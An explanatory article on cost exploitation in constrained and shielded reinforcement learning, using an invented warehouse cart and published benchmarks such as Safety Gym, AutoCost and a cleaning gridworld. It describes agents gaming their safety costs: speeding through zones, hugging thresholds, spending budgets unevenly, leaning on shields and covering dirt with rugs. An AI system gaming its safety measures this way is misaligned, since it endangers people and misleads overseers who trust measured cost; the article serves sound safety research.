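# Cost and constraint exploitation in constrained and shielded reinforcement learning

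## Cost budgets, shields and how a policy can exploit them

Constrained reinforcement learning and shielding are two methods for making a system that learns by trial and error safer. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on a measured cost. Shielding places a component between the learner and the world that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A trained system can respect the limit, run behind the shield and still be dangerous. Sometimes training itself is the cause, because the behaviour that scored best met the wording of the constraint and defeated its purpose. Exploitation is the word for that outcome. (Reinforcement learning also has an older, unrelated use of the word: taking the best action known so far, as opposed to exploring new ones.)

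### Return, cost and budget

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, its position, speed and sensor readings), chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the total reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the average return.

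A designer can put safety into the reward as a penalty, but then has to guess how large the penalty should be. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after paying the fines. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that nobody can check before training which fine corresponds to which level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the fine is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. In their alternative, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine (technically, the multiplier) until the car meets that rate.

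The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a model of the environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The constrained kind adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

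Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is an episode it produces, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over the episodes the policy might produce. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$.

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined them into a single cost, with $c_t = 1$ for a step that contains any unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Binary costs like this are still common. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) uses them for breaking a speed limit, leaving a permitted region and touching the ground with a restricted limb, although some of its other costs grow with the size of the breach.

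The budget limits only the average cost. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant that must stay below a maximum temperature. A CMDP keeps the expected cost of overheating across many episodes under a threshold, but it does not forbid overheating in any one of them.

The formula also doesn't favour a policy that stays far below the budget over one that only just meets it. Ray and colleagues count this as an advantage. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower number no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the threshold marks this point. The argument is good if the cost measures the harm itself, but if the cost measures something that only tends to accompany harm, the threshold marks a saturation point for that quantity and not for the harm.

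### Shields

A shield works on individual actions while the system runs. The idea comes from the engineering of reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs, for which Bloem and colleagues proposed automatically constructed shields in 2015. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, fitted it to a learning agent. They wanted the agent to be free to do as it liked whenever that was safe, and they wanted the protection to hold during training as well as afterwards. (On priority there is some doubt. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, credits the first shields for reinforcement learning to another 2017 paper, by Könighofer and colleagues. Bettina Könighofer is also an author of the Alshiekh paper.)

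A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the policy propose any action. If the proposed action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one, which is called an intervention.

People often choose between pre-shielding and post-shielding for convenience. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as "masked" versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding works with almost any learner, and even with a policy that has finished training. It also lets evaluators log what the policy would have done without the shield, which they can't do with pre-shielding because the policy never proposes an unsafe action.

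*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function that assigns to each state $s$ a set $\nabla(s)$ of allowed actions. If the policy's choice $\pi(s)$ is in that set, the agent executes it; if not, the agent executes another action from the set. The shield therefore never changes an allowed action, even one that is reckless by a standard nobody specified.

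Building a shield requires a safety specification and a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate both with a hot-water tank. Their specification requires the water level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the inlet valve to stay open or closed for three seconds after each switch. In their model, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second.

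An algorithm uses these to solve a game in which the environment is the opponent. It marks every state that violates the specification, then every state from which the environment could force the tank into a marked state whatever the controller did, and repeats the second step until no new state qualifies. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the tank in unmarked states whatever the environment does. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres still meets the specification, but opening the valve commits it to three seconds of inflow, which could add as much as six litres while nothing flows out.

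Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can violate its specification only after the environment has done something that the model ruled out. The *Communications of the ACM* overview gives a practical example of this limit. A shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Treating the environment as an opponent can also make a shield too strict to use. A delivery drone, for instance, cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if, after that action, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next $h$ steps is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$.

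A shield that checks only whether the specification is achievable from the current state can let a policy violate it, as the overview shows with a small example. The specification allows a probability of at most 0.1 of reaching a bad state within four steps, and any policy that takes the risky action B at most once satisfies it. The shield allows B at the first step because careful behaviour from then on would keep the total risk within the limit. At the second step it repeats the calculation without counting the risk already taken, and allows B again. A policy that takes B every time therefore passes every check but violates the specification. Some shields track earlier risks, but they tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

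When no trustworthy model is available, some recent shields learn one, so their protection depends on how accurate the learned estimates are. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates itself using data the agent generates as it acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces hand-written constraints with a safety critic, a learned function that predicts whether the system will stay safe over the coming steps, and changes the proposed action only as much as that prediction requires.

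### A warehouse cart

An invented example is a delivery cart that shares warehouse aisles with people. It earns reward for deliveries and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Each step within 1 metre of a person has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, and the budget is 25, so the cart may be within 1 metre of a person for an average of 2.5 seconds per episode.

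The example is invented, but its numbers follow a convention in the field. For instance, *ROSARL* (2023) set a limit of 25, taken from Ray and colleagues, for its comparison methods in an environment with 1,000-step episodes.

The cart's budget uses a plain sum of costs over the episode. Many versions of the CMDP instead discount future costs by multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Later violations therefore count for less, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses the discounted form and requires the limit to be on the same scale as the discounted sum.

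This affects how the cart can behave. If its builders left the limit at 25 and trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, the cart could keep clear of people for the first 138 steps, then stay within a metre of somebody for the remaining 862, and its discounted cost would be just under 25.

Suppose that the cart, with its plain budget, averages a cost of 40. This is an ordinary violation. It is visible in the measured average, and the builders can train longer, raise the penalty on cost or slow the cart down. If the true average is 27 but the builders measure 24 because they ran too few episodes, that is also an ordinary violation, combined with a measurement error. A single episode that costs 60 does not violate this budget if the policy averages 20.

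Exploitation is a different problem because the measured cost looks acceptable. The cart's average cost is 24, so the builders approve it even though it endangers people in the warehouse.

### Three forms of exploitation

This can happen because the cost doesn't measure the harm, because the budget limits an average that hides the harm, or because the policy relies on the shield for safety. The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. Training compares behaviours by their return and measured cost, and shifts the policy towards those that do better. When a harm affects neither number, training favours the more harmful behaviour if that behaviour delivers slightly more parcels.

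Ray and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions that only look correct can produce unsafe agents, and that critics say constrained reinforcement learning just moves this problem from the reward to the cost. They do not claim that constraints remove the problem. They answer that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as they do rewards, and they conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" will carry over from task to task better than a reward function does. That is a reason to keep costs separate from rewards, but it does not ensure that any particular cost is correct.

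The cart's cost is wrong in two ways: it is zero for passing a person at full speed at a distance of 1.1 metres, and it is lower for faster passes because it counts time. A cart that drives straight past a standing person at a distance of half a metre covers about 1.7 metres inside the zone where cost accrues. That takes about 17 steps at 1 metre per second and about 6 at 3 metres per second. Tripling the speed therefore cuts the cost by two thirds, while multiplying the energy of a possible impact by nine. It also delivers the parcels sooner, which improves the return, so both return and cost push the policy towards more dangerous driving.

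Published benchmarks contain omissions of the simpler kind, which are harmless because the designers made them openly. In one Safety Gym task, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. The scene also contains a vase, which represents fragile objects, but hitting it adds no cost. The robot can therefore hit the vase in every episode and still have a cost of zero. A shield's specification can have the same kind of omission.

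Even if a cost measures the right thing, a budget that limits only its average can hide harm. If the budget is an average of 25 per episode, a cart that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode meets it exactly, and so does one that incurs no cost in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth, where it follows close behind someone for the whole 100 seconds. Optimisation can favour the uneven pattern. If one episode in forty has a crowd on the highest-reward route, the other episodes leave some of the budget unused, and the policy gains the most reward by using it to drive close to people in the crowd.

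The same thing can happen within one episode, since brief brushes past 25 people incur the same total cost as pressing against one person for 2.5 seconds without a break. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to expected-cost limits in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* because these limits treat rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose measuring how long each unbroken run of unsafe steps lasts.

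Finally, suppose the builders add a post-posed shield that brakes the cart before it can come within a metre of anyone. As long as the shield's model of how people move is accurate, the measured cost is now zero for every policy, including one that aims straight at people and lets the shield brake. If braking loses less time than steering round people, that policy gets a higher return than one that steers round them.

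Alshiekh and colleagues anticipated this. In one version of their training, the learner credits its unsafe proposal with the reward that the shield's substitute earned, and they note that the agent then "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". They did not regard this as a problem, since the shield replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action, but they concluded that the shield has to stay on after training. They say the same of their other version, which penalises unsafe proposals, because the penalty does not guarantee that the agent will stop making them.

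A policy relies on the shield if it is safe or competent only while the shield corrects it. Builders may accept this reliance as a division of labour if they plan to keep the shield for the life of the cart and have good grounds to trust it. Reliance becomes exploitation when they also count on the policy as a second line of defence if a sensor fails or a person moves in a way that the model excluded. Builders can't tell from the record of executed actions whether the policy provides that defence.

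## Writing a cost that measures the harm

The warehouse cart incurs a fixed cost for each step it spends within 1 metre of a person. A fast pass takes fewer of these steps than a slow one, so it incurs less total cost. With this indicator cost, the budget can even rule out careful driving.

Suppose the cart steers round a standing person and covers 2 metres inside the zone. At 0.5 metres per second this takes 4 seconds, or 40 steps, so a single pass per episode has a cost of 40 and exceeds the budget of 25. At 2 metres per second the same path takes 10 steps, so the cart can pass two people per episode at a total cost of 20 and stay within the budget, even though it has sixteen times the kinetic energy on each pass. In effect the builders have imposed a minimum speed of 0.8 metres per second on a cart that passes one person per episode.

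The obvious repair is to weight each step by the cart's speed, but this achieves less than one might expect. A path of length $L$ at constant speed $v$ takes $L/(v\,\Delta t)$ steps, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. If each step inside the zone costs $v^k$, the whole pass costs

$$C = \frac{L}{v\,\Delta t}\, v^k = \frac{L}{\Delta t}\, v^{k-1} = 20\, v^{k-1}$$

for $L = 2$ metres and $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds. With $k = 1$ the speed cancels out. The cost now measures distance travelled near people, every pass costs 20, and the policy still gains return by hurrying.

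| Cost of a step inside the zone | One pass at 0.5 m/s | One pass at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| $v$ | 20 | 20 |
| $v^2$ | 10 | 40 |
| $v^3$ | 5 | 80 |

Squaring the speed reverses the incentive. A budget of 25 now allows two gentle passes but not one fast one, and a cart that passes one person per episode has to stay at or below 1.25 metres per second. The square is not enough if a pass is equally likely to end in a collision at any speed. The expected impact energy of a pass then grows with $v^2$, so the cost of a step has to grow with $v^3$, because a faster pass takes fewer steps.

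The budget also needs revising. The old budget of 25 allowed 2.5 seconds near people, but that number has no clear meaning under the new cost. The builders could choose a driving pattern they would accept, such as one pass per episode at 1 metre per second, and use its cost, 20, as the new budget.

The squared cost also has a gap, because it is zero when a cart stands still against a person, even if the cart is pinning them to a shelf. Adding a constant 0.2 for each step inside the zone fixes this. The total cost is then 18 for the gentle pass, 42 for the fast pass, and 200 for a whole episode spent motionless beside a person.

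### Events, thresholds and margins

The builders could also count events instead of steps, adding a cost of 1 each time the cart enters the zone. Hurrying through would no longer lower the cost, but once inside, the cart could stay there at no further cost. Following one worker closely for 100 seconds would cost 1, while passing close to two workers would cost 2, so a return-maximising policy would enter once and stay whenever the route allowed it. Counting steps suits harm that builds up with exposure, while counting events suits sudden harm, such as an impact. Since a cart can cause both kinds of harm, the builders have a reason to include both counts in the cost.

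A cost with a sharp threshold gives the policy no incentive to stay further away than the threshold. If a wider detour takes longer, training pushes the cart towards passing at 1.01 metres, where a small sensor error or a step sideways puts the person inside the zone. The default cost in the gridworld *Island Navigation* also has a sharp threshold. It is 1 when the agent enters the water around the island. The environment labels the cells next to the water "danger", but their cost is 0, the same as inland.

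Adding a margin makes the cost start before the harm occurs. The cart's cost could rise from 0 at 1.5 metres to its full value at 1 metre, and the policy would then trade distance against time. The learner would also get a warning signal before it first breaks the rule. However, the cart may become so cautious that it never passes anybody in a narrow aisle. Margin costs also use up the budget when nobody has been at risk, so the average cost no longer shows how often the cart came within a metre. Builders who add a margin should log the original indicator separately.

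### What Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium charge for

Most published results on constrained reinforcement learning for simulated robots rely on costs that the researchers did not write themselves. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) presented the maintained successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym and tested sixteen algorithms on it with a cost limit of 25. According to its *Safe Navigation* documentation page, the navigation tasks test whether an agent can do its job "without dangerous collisions or contact".

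The commonest danger in these tasks is the hazard, a circle on the floor that the robot can drive through without feeling anything. Published descriptions of its cost disagree. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, give the Safety Gym version as

$$c = \max(0,\; R - d)$$

where $R$ is the hazard's radius and $d$ is the robot's distance from its centre, so the cost is the depth of the intrusion. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also describes a cost proportional to depth for Safety-Gymnasium's goal tasks, whereas *ProSh* (2025) describes a plain 1 on contact, like the combined indicator that Ray and colleagues used. The difference matters to anyone comparing results. Under the indicator, a total of 25 means 25 steps inside hazards. Under the depth version it could mean a far longer stay near the edge of one.

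Neither version includes speed, so a robot that crosses a hazard along the same line at twice the speed spends half as many steps there and incurs roughly half the cost. Scaling the cost with depth just encourages the robot to cross near the edge. Pillars, which are solid, have a similar problem. The definition from He and colleagues assigns a cost of 1 to each step in contact, so a hard collision that throws the robot clear can have a lower total cost than a slow scrape along the side.

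Safety-Gymnasium also keeps the vase that Safety Gym left out of the cost. The code in its *Task Example* places one vase in the first level of the goal task and excludes it from the cost. The second level has ten vases and includes them in the cost.

In the velocity tasks, simulated legged robots earn reward for running forward and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. (The main text of Ji and colleagues' paper describes the cost as the speed itself, but an appendix gives the yes/no rule.) *ProSh* puts the limit at half the top speed reached in training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists the exact values, including 0.7402 for the one-legged hopper and 2.6222 for the four-legged ant. An ant therefore incurs no cost for a step at 2.62, and the same cost at 2.63 as at 5.

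Ji and colleagues' results are consistent with robots running close to the speed limit. Without a constraint, the standard learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trained an ant to a return of about 5,900 and a cost of 944. PPO-Lagrangian, the same algorithm with a multiplier on cost, reached a return of about 3,222 and a cost of 5. It kept 55% of the return under a limit of roughly half the top speed, although return is only a rough guide to speed. The benchmark rewards running close to the limit. The builders of a real robot with a noisy speed estimate and a wet floor would want a margin below the limit, but this cost does not penalise a policy for leaving none.

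In some benchmark tasks, such as those for some robots in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the cost of a step is the robot's current speed. This cost has the same flaw as the $k = 1$ cart's, because the total over a given distance is the same at every speed. In an episode of fixed length, the budget caps the average speed, and a robot can meet it by alternating sprints with rests.

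### Searching for a better cost

He et al. began by training robots in Safety Gym with a cost limit of zero, using PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep every policy update within the limit. Both methods still produced violations after training had converged. Tightening the limit below zero didn't help PPO-Lagrangian. CPO stopped producing violations at a limit of −1, but its return dropped sharply.

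They then rewrote the cost by hand. In one version, the cost at each step was how far the robot had moved towards the nearest danger, $\max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\, 0)$, where $d_t$ is the distance to that danger at step $t$. The results depended on the algorithm. CPO reached zero violations with a poor return, and PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero with a good one.

Another version dropped the maximum and set the cost to $d_{t-1} - d_t$, which is negative when the robot moves away. Neither algorithm reached zero violations with it. He et al. attribute this to the negative values, which make a limit of zero meaningless. Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel and the total cost over an episode is $d_0 - d_T$, the starting distance minus the final one. A robot could drive through a hazard and cancel all the cost it had accumulated by driving away afterwards.

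AutoCost automates the rewriting by adding a second cost to the given one. A neural network with 41 parameters computes this second cost using only the robot's readings of nearby dangers. The search starts with 50 random networks. For each network, it trains one robot with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian, then ranks the network by how much of the original cost the trained robots still incur. It keeps the best tenth and changes them randomly to produce the next generation. Once enough networks reach zero violations, the search ranks those by return.

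He and colleagues ran the search in a single environment and tested the winning network there and in three others, over five training runs. Both algorithms converged to zero violations in all four environments with the added cost, and neither did without it. The result also held for a wheeled car. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations while doing anything useful, because CPO failed to learn the task with or without the added cost. Return generally fell, as one would expect from more cautious driving.

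A map of the winning cost shows that the network penalizes the robot in a ring around each hazard, so the search had reproduced the safety margin. A hand-made margin three times the usual size also removed all violations, but with a much lower return.

AutoCost's search measures violations with the original cost, so "zero violations" means zero under that cost. If the original cost ignores speed, nothing in the search's score favours an addition that discourages speed. AutoCost makes policies comply more strictly with a given definition of harm, but it doesn't supply that definition.

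### Learning the cost from feedback

People can often recognise dangerous driving without being able to write a formula for it, so another approach is to learn the cost from their judgements. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) do this in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. An evaluator reviews segments of episodes produced by the current policy and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A neural network learns a yes/no cost from these labels, PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy on that cost, and the cycle repeats.

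The labels apply to segments, but the cost has to apply to steps. Chirra and colleagues simply give every step the label of its segment. An unsafe step then always gets the right label, while a safe step gets the wrong one whenever it shares a segment with an unsafe step. Let $d_g(s,a)$ and $d_b(s,a)$ be the frequencies with which action $a$ in state $s$ occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The best-fitting network estimates the probability that the step is safe as

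$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)}$$

and the learned cost is 1 wherever this falls below one half. If the warehouse cart crosses a loading bay shortly before most of its near misses, the bay itself may acquire a cost, although nothing dangerous happens there.

This error can only raise the learned cost above the true one, so a policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state. Gaps in coverage matter because training moves the policy towards states with high reward and low estimated cost, which can include unlabelled states that the network wrongly takes for safe. Chirra and colleagues reduce this danger by sending the evaluator episodes that contain enough states not yet seen. In their comparison, this took about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than choosing episodes at random or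 by the network's uncertainty, which used 2,000 queries each.

They tested the method on eleven benchmark tasks, with six training runs each, and compared its average with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. In a goal task with a cost limit of 40, the method had a return of 24.7 and a true cost of 35.1, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 26.2 and a true cost of 34.2. In a task where a simple robot circles inside a boundary, the method had a return of 36.4 and broke the rule on 1.9% of steps, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 45.3 and broke it on 0.4%. The method came within about 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's performance in seven of the eleven tasks.

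The overestimate is clearest in the car version of the circling task, where the return was 9.4 against 14.3, with slightly fewer violations. Chirra and colleagues found that raising the budget by a constant recovered some of the lost return. The guarantee still holds only if the constant is no larger than the bias. Nobody knows the bias in advance, so builders who tune the constant by watching the return could easily set it too high.

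These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so they had none of the errors that human evaluators make when they get tired, miss something or change their minds. In the goal and pushing tasks, the script labelled single steps, which removes the problem of mixed segments. Human evaluators' oversights would become part of the cost, and the proof doesn't cover them because it assumes the evaluator's standard is correct.

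The learned cost did transfer between robots. It was learned with a simple two-actuator robot, then frozen and used to train a four-legged robot on the goal task. The four-legged robot had a true cost of 37.3 and a return of 1.20, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 when it was trained with the true cost. This modestly supports the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that rules about harm transfer more easily than rewards do, although here the robot changed and the task stayed the same.

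### Exploited costs on record

Clear published cases of a constrained agent exploiting the definition of its cost seem to be rare. The examples that look most similar involve a different problem, such as an agent exploiting its reward. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which learns constraints from expert demonstrations, includes an agent that should travel round a track but earns more reward by stepping back and forth on one tile. The constraint was used to prevent this behaviour.

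*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) also uses a cost as a remedy. A simulated cleaning robot earned reward when a sensor counted fewer dirty cells, and it learned to cover dirt with rugs. In the final test, it covered two patches and delivered none to the bin. Osei then added a cost of 1 each time the robot covered dirt and a cost of 1 if it ended an episode while still carrying dirt. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

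In that small world, the cost equals the gap between the sensor's count and the real deliveries, because covering and carrying are the only ways to clear a cell without delivering the dirt. There is no such complete list of ways for a warehouse. Demonstrations of proper cleaning also contributed to the improvement. They made up half of each training batch, and in an earlier version, where newer data overwrote them, performance fell back towards that of the original robot.

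Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that existing algorithms "exploit the higher cost allowance" when the limit rises from 0 to 15, and become less safe with little increase in return on the easier tasks. These policies are using the budget they were given, not exploiting a flaw in the cost itself.

The shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because researchers in this field usually measure safety with the same cost they train on. A policy that exploits a gap in that cost would appear in their results as a success.

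Finding such a policy requires a second measure of harm. Suppose the cart with the original indicator makes one pass per episode, at 0.5 metres per second early in training and at 2 metres per second later. Its cost falls from 40 to 10, so it seems to be learning to be careful. A log of its speed at the closest point would show the impact energy rising sixteenfold. The main sign of exploitation is that measured cost falls while an independent measure of harm stays level or rises.

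The second measure has to be based on something other than the original cost. Wagner and colleagues report the share of episodes without any violation beside the average cost, and the two can rank algorithms differently. In one pushing task, their own method averaged a cost of 14 with 71% of episodes free of violations, while an older algorithm averaged 19 with 81%. Together, the figures help show how violations are spread over episodes, but both are calculated from the same cost and miss whatever it misses. For the cart, better second measures are hard-braking events, near-miss reports from workers, and ratings of randomly chosen videos by people who haven't seen the cost. Builders also have to avoid using these measures to train policies or choose between them, since otherwise the measures become targets too.

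Stored episodes can reveal a policy that keeps just outside a threshold. The builders can plot the cart's closest distance to each person and look for a cluster just beyond 1 metre, or recompute the cost with a zone of 1.2 metres. The wider zone will raise the cost of any policy, but if it raises the trained cart's cost far more than that of a human driver on the same routes, the cart has learned where the original threshold is.

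## How a learner uses up an average cost budget

Even if the cart's builders rewrite the cost so that it measures harm well, the budget still limits only the average. The usual training method raises that average to the limit whenever a higher cost allows a higher return.

### A price on cost

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost per episode and $d$ the budget. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It charges the policy $\lambda$ units of return for each unit of cost above the budget and credits it at the same rate for each unit below:

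$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The price $\lambda$ is the multiplier. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, write the constrained problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda)$$

This problem has the same solution as the CMDP. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ arbitrarily low. If a policy is within budget, $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the return. The maximum is therefore reached by the policy with the highest return among those within budget.

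In practice, the learner improves the policy under the current Lagrange multiplier, adjusts the multiplier, and repeats, rather than finding the worst multiplier for every policy. This amounts to swapping the maximum and the minimum, which doesn't change the answer if at least one policy stays strictly under the budget. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) sets out this standard condition.

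At a fixed price, improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. The price then changes by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

where $k$ counts the updates and $\eta$ is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation: it rises while cost is above the budget and can fall once the policy has become cautious.

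If training settles, the multiplier has stopped moving. That can happen in two ways: the cost equals $d$, or the multiplier is zero and the cost is no higher than $d$. Both cases satisfy

$$\lambda^{*}\,\bigl(J_C(\pi^{*}) - d\bigr) = 0$$

a condition known as complementary slackness. Now suppose that every policy with the highest possible return breaks the budget. Then $\lambda^{*}$ can't be zero, because at a price of zero the learner would choose one of those policies. So the cost must equal $d$, and the solution spends the whole budget.

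### Two policies and a budget of 25

Suppose the cart has two ways of working. Policy A takes the long way round and has a return of 10 and a cost of 0 in every episode. Policy B drives through the busy aisle and has a return of 30 and a cost of 100. The budget is 25. If the cart uses B in a fraction $p$ of its episodes, then

$$L = 10 + 20p - \lambda(100p - 25) = 10 + 25\lambda + p\,(20 - 100\lambda)$$

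When the Lagrange multiplier is below 0.2, the last term is positive and the learner should always use B; above 0.2, it should always use A. At exactly 0.2, every $p$ gives $L = 15$, and the cart meets the constraint exactly at $p = 0.25$, with a return of 15 and a mean cost of 25. One episode in four then costs 100, four times the budget.

Suppose the builders also find a policy C that costs 25 in every episode and has a return of 14. The mixture of A and B has a return one unit higher. If C had a return of 16, it would beat the mixture, so uneven use of the budget isn't inevitable. Uneven use gives the higher return when the most dangerous behaviour yields the most return per unit of cost.

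The learner also uses up improvements in safety. Suppose a better route through the busy aisle halves the cost of B to 50. The best mixture now uses B in half of all episodes, which raises the return to 20 but leaves the mean cost at 25, so the people in the aisle are no safer on average.

Some average cost budgets can only be used up unevenly. In the benchmark task PointGather, a simulated robot collects apples and avoids bombs. The budget is an average of 0.1 per game, but each bomb costs 1, so no single game can cost 0.1. Sun and colleagues explain that this budget permits one bomb every ten games on average.

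The mixture is an example of a general result. Following earlier work by Eitan Altman, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise. Without a budget, there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state at each step, and a planner can find it by working backwards from the end of the episode. With a budget, that method can fail because the right action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in all the others.

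The geometry of the problem explains why two policies were enough. In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) write the CMDP as a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the long-run shares of time that the policy spends taking each action in each state. Deterministic policies are the corners of the set of achievable shares. A budget cuts off part of that set, and the best remaining point is either one of the original corners or a point where the cut crosses an edge between two of them. With a single budget, an optimal policy can therefore be built by mixing at most two deterministic ones.

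The constraint can be active even when the best policy is deterministic. If policy C had a return of 20 at a cost of 25, it would be the best policy and would use the whole budget without any randomness. Zheng and Ratliff's remark that the constraint is not active if the best policy is deterministic is therefore too strong.

Engineers sometimes switch off randomisation at deployment, so that the policy always takes its most probable action. A cart that chose B with probability 0.25 in training would then always choose A, which is safe but slow. With a budget of 60, the cart would choose B with probability 0.6 in training but always choose B after deployment, at a cost of 100 per episode. Builders should test the policy as it will run in deployment.

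The mixture doesn't show up in the usual training curves, where mean cost is 25 and the multiplier is near 0.2, as in a successful run. It does show up in a histogram of cost per episode, with three quarters of the episodes at 0 and the rest at 100. The spread also makes the average harder to verify. The standard deviation is about 43, so the mean of 100 test episodes has a standard error of 4.3, and reducing that to 1 takes nearly 1,900 episodes.

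### When the environment rolls the dice

A policy that never randomises can spend its budget just as unevenly if the environment is random. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*. An agent with a budget of 0.5 chooses once between two actions. The first always costs 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.5. The second costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and gives a reward of 0.8.

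Both actions have an expected cost of 0.5, so both satisfy an average budget, and the second has the higher reward. Chen and colleagues argue that methods built on expected cost, including those of Efroni and colleagues, therefore converge to always taking the second action, so that half of the episodes cost twice the budget.

In the setting that Chen and colleagues study, an episode ends as soon as its cost exceeds the budget. The agent then loses the second action's reward of 0.8 half the time, so that action is worth only 0.4 on average, less than the first. Expected-cost methods correctly solve the problem as the CMDP defines it, in which one episode may exceed the budget if another makes up for it. Whether that definition fits depends on the real system. A factory may be able to average its energy use over a month, but a robot whose battery runs out halfway through a job can't use charge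 left over from the day before.

### Costs that come late

If the CMDP discounts cost, violations late in an episode can almost disappear from the accounts. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only

$$100 \times 0.99^{500} \approx 0.66$$

to the total. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it would add about 61. If a cart incurs cost at an even rate over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.99 gives the entire second half of the episode less than 1% of the weight.

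Limiting the discounted cost instead doesn't fix this. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of about 2.5, so that becomes the equivalent limit. A cart can still meet it by keeping clear of people for 367 steps and then staying within a metre of someone for the remaining 633, for an undiscounted cost of 633.

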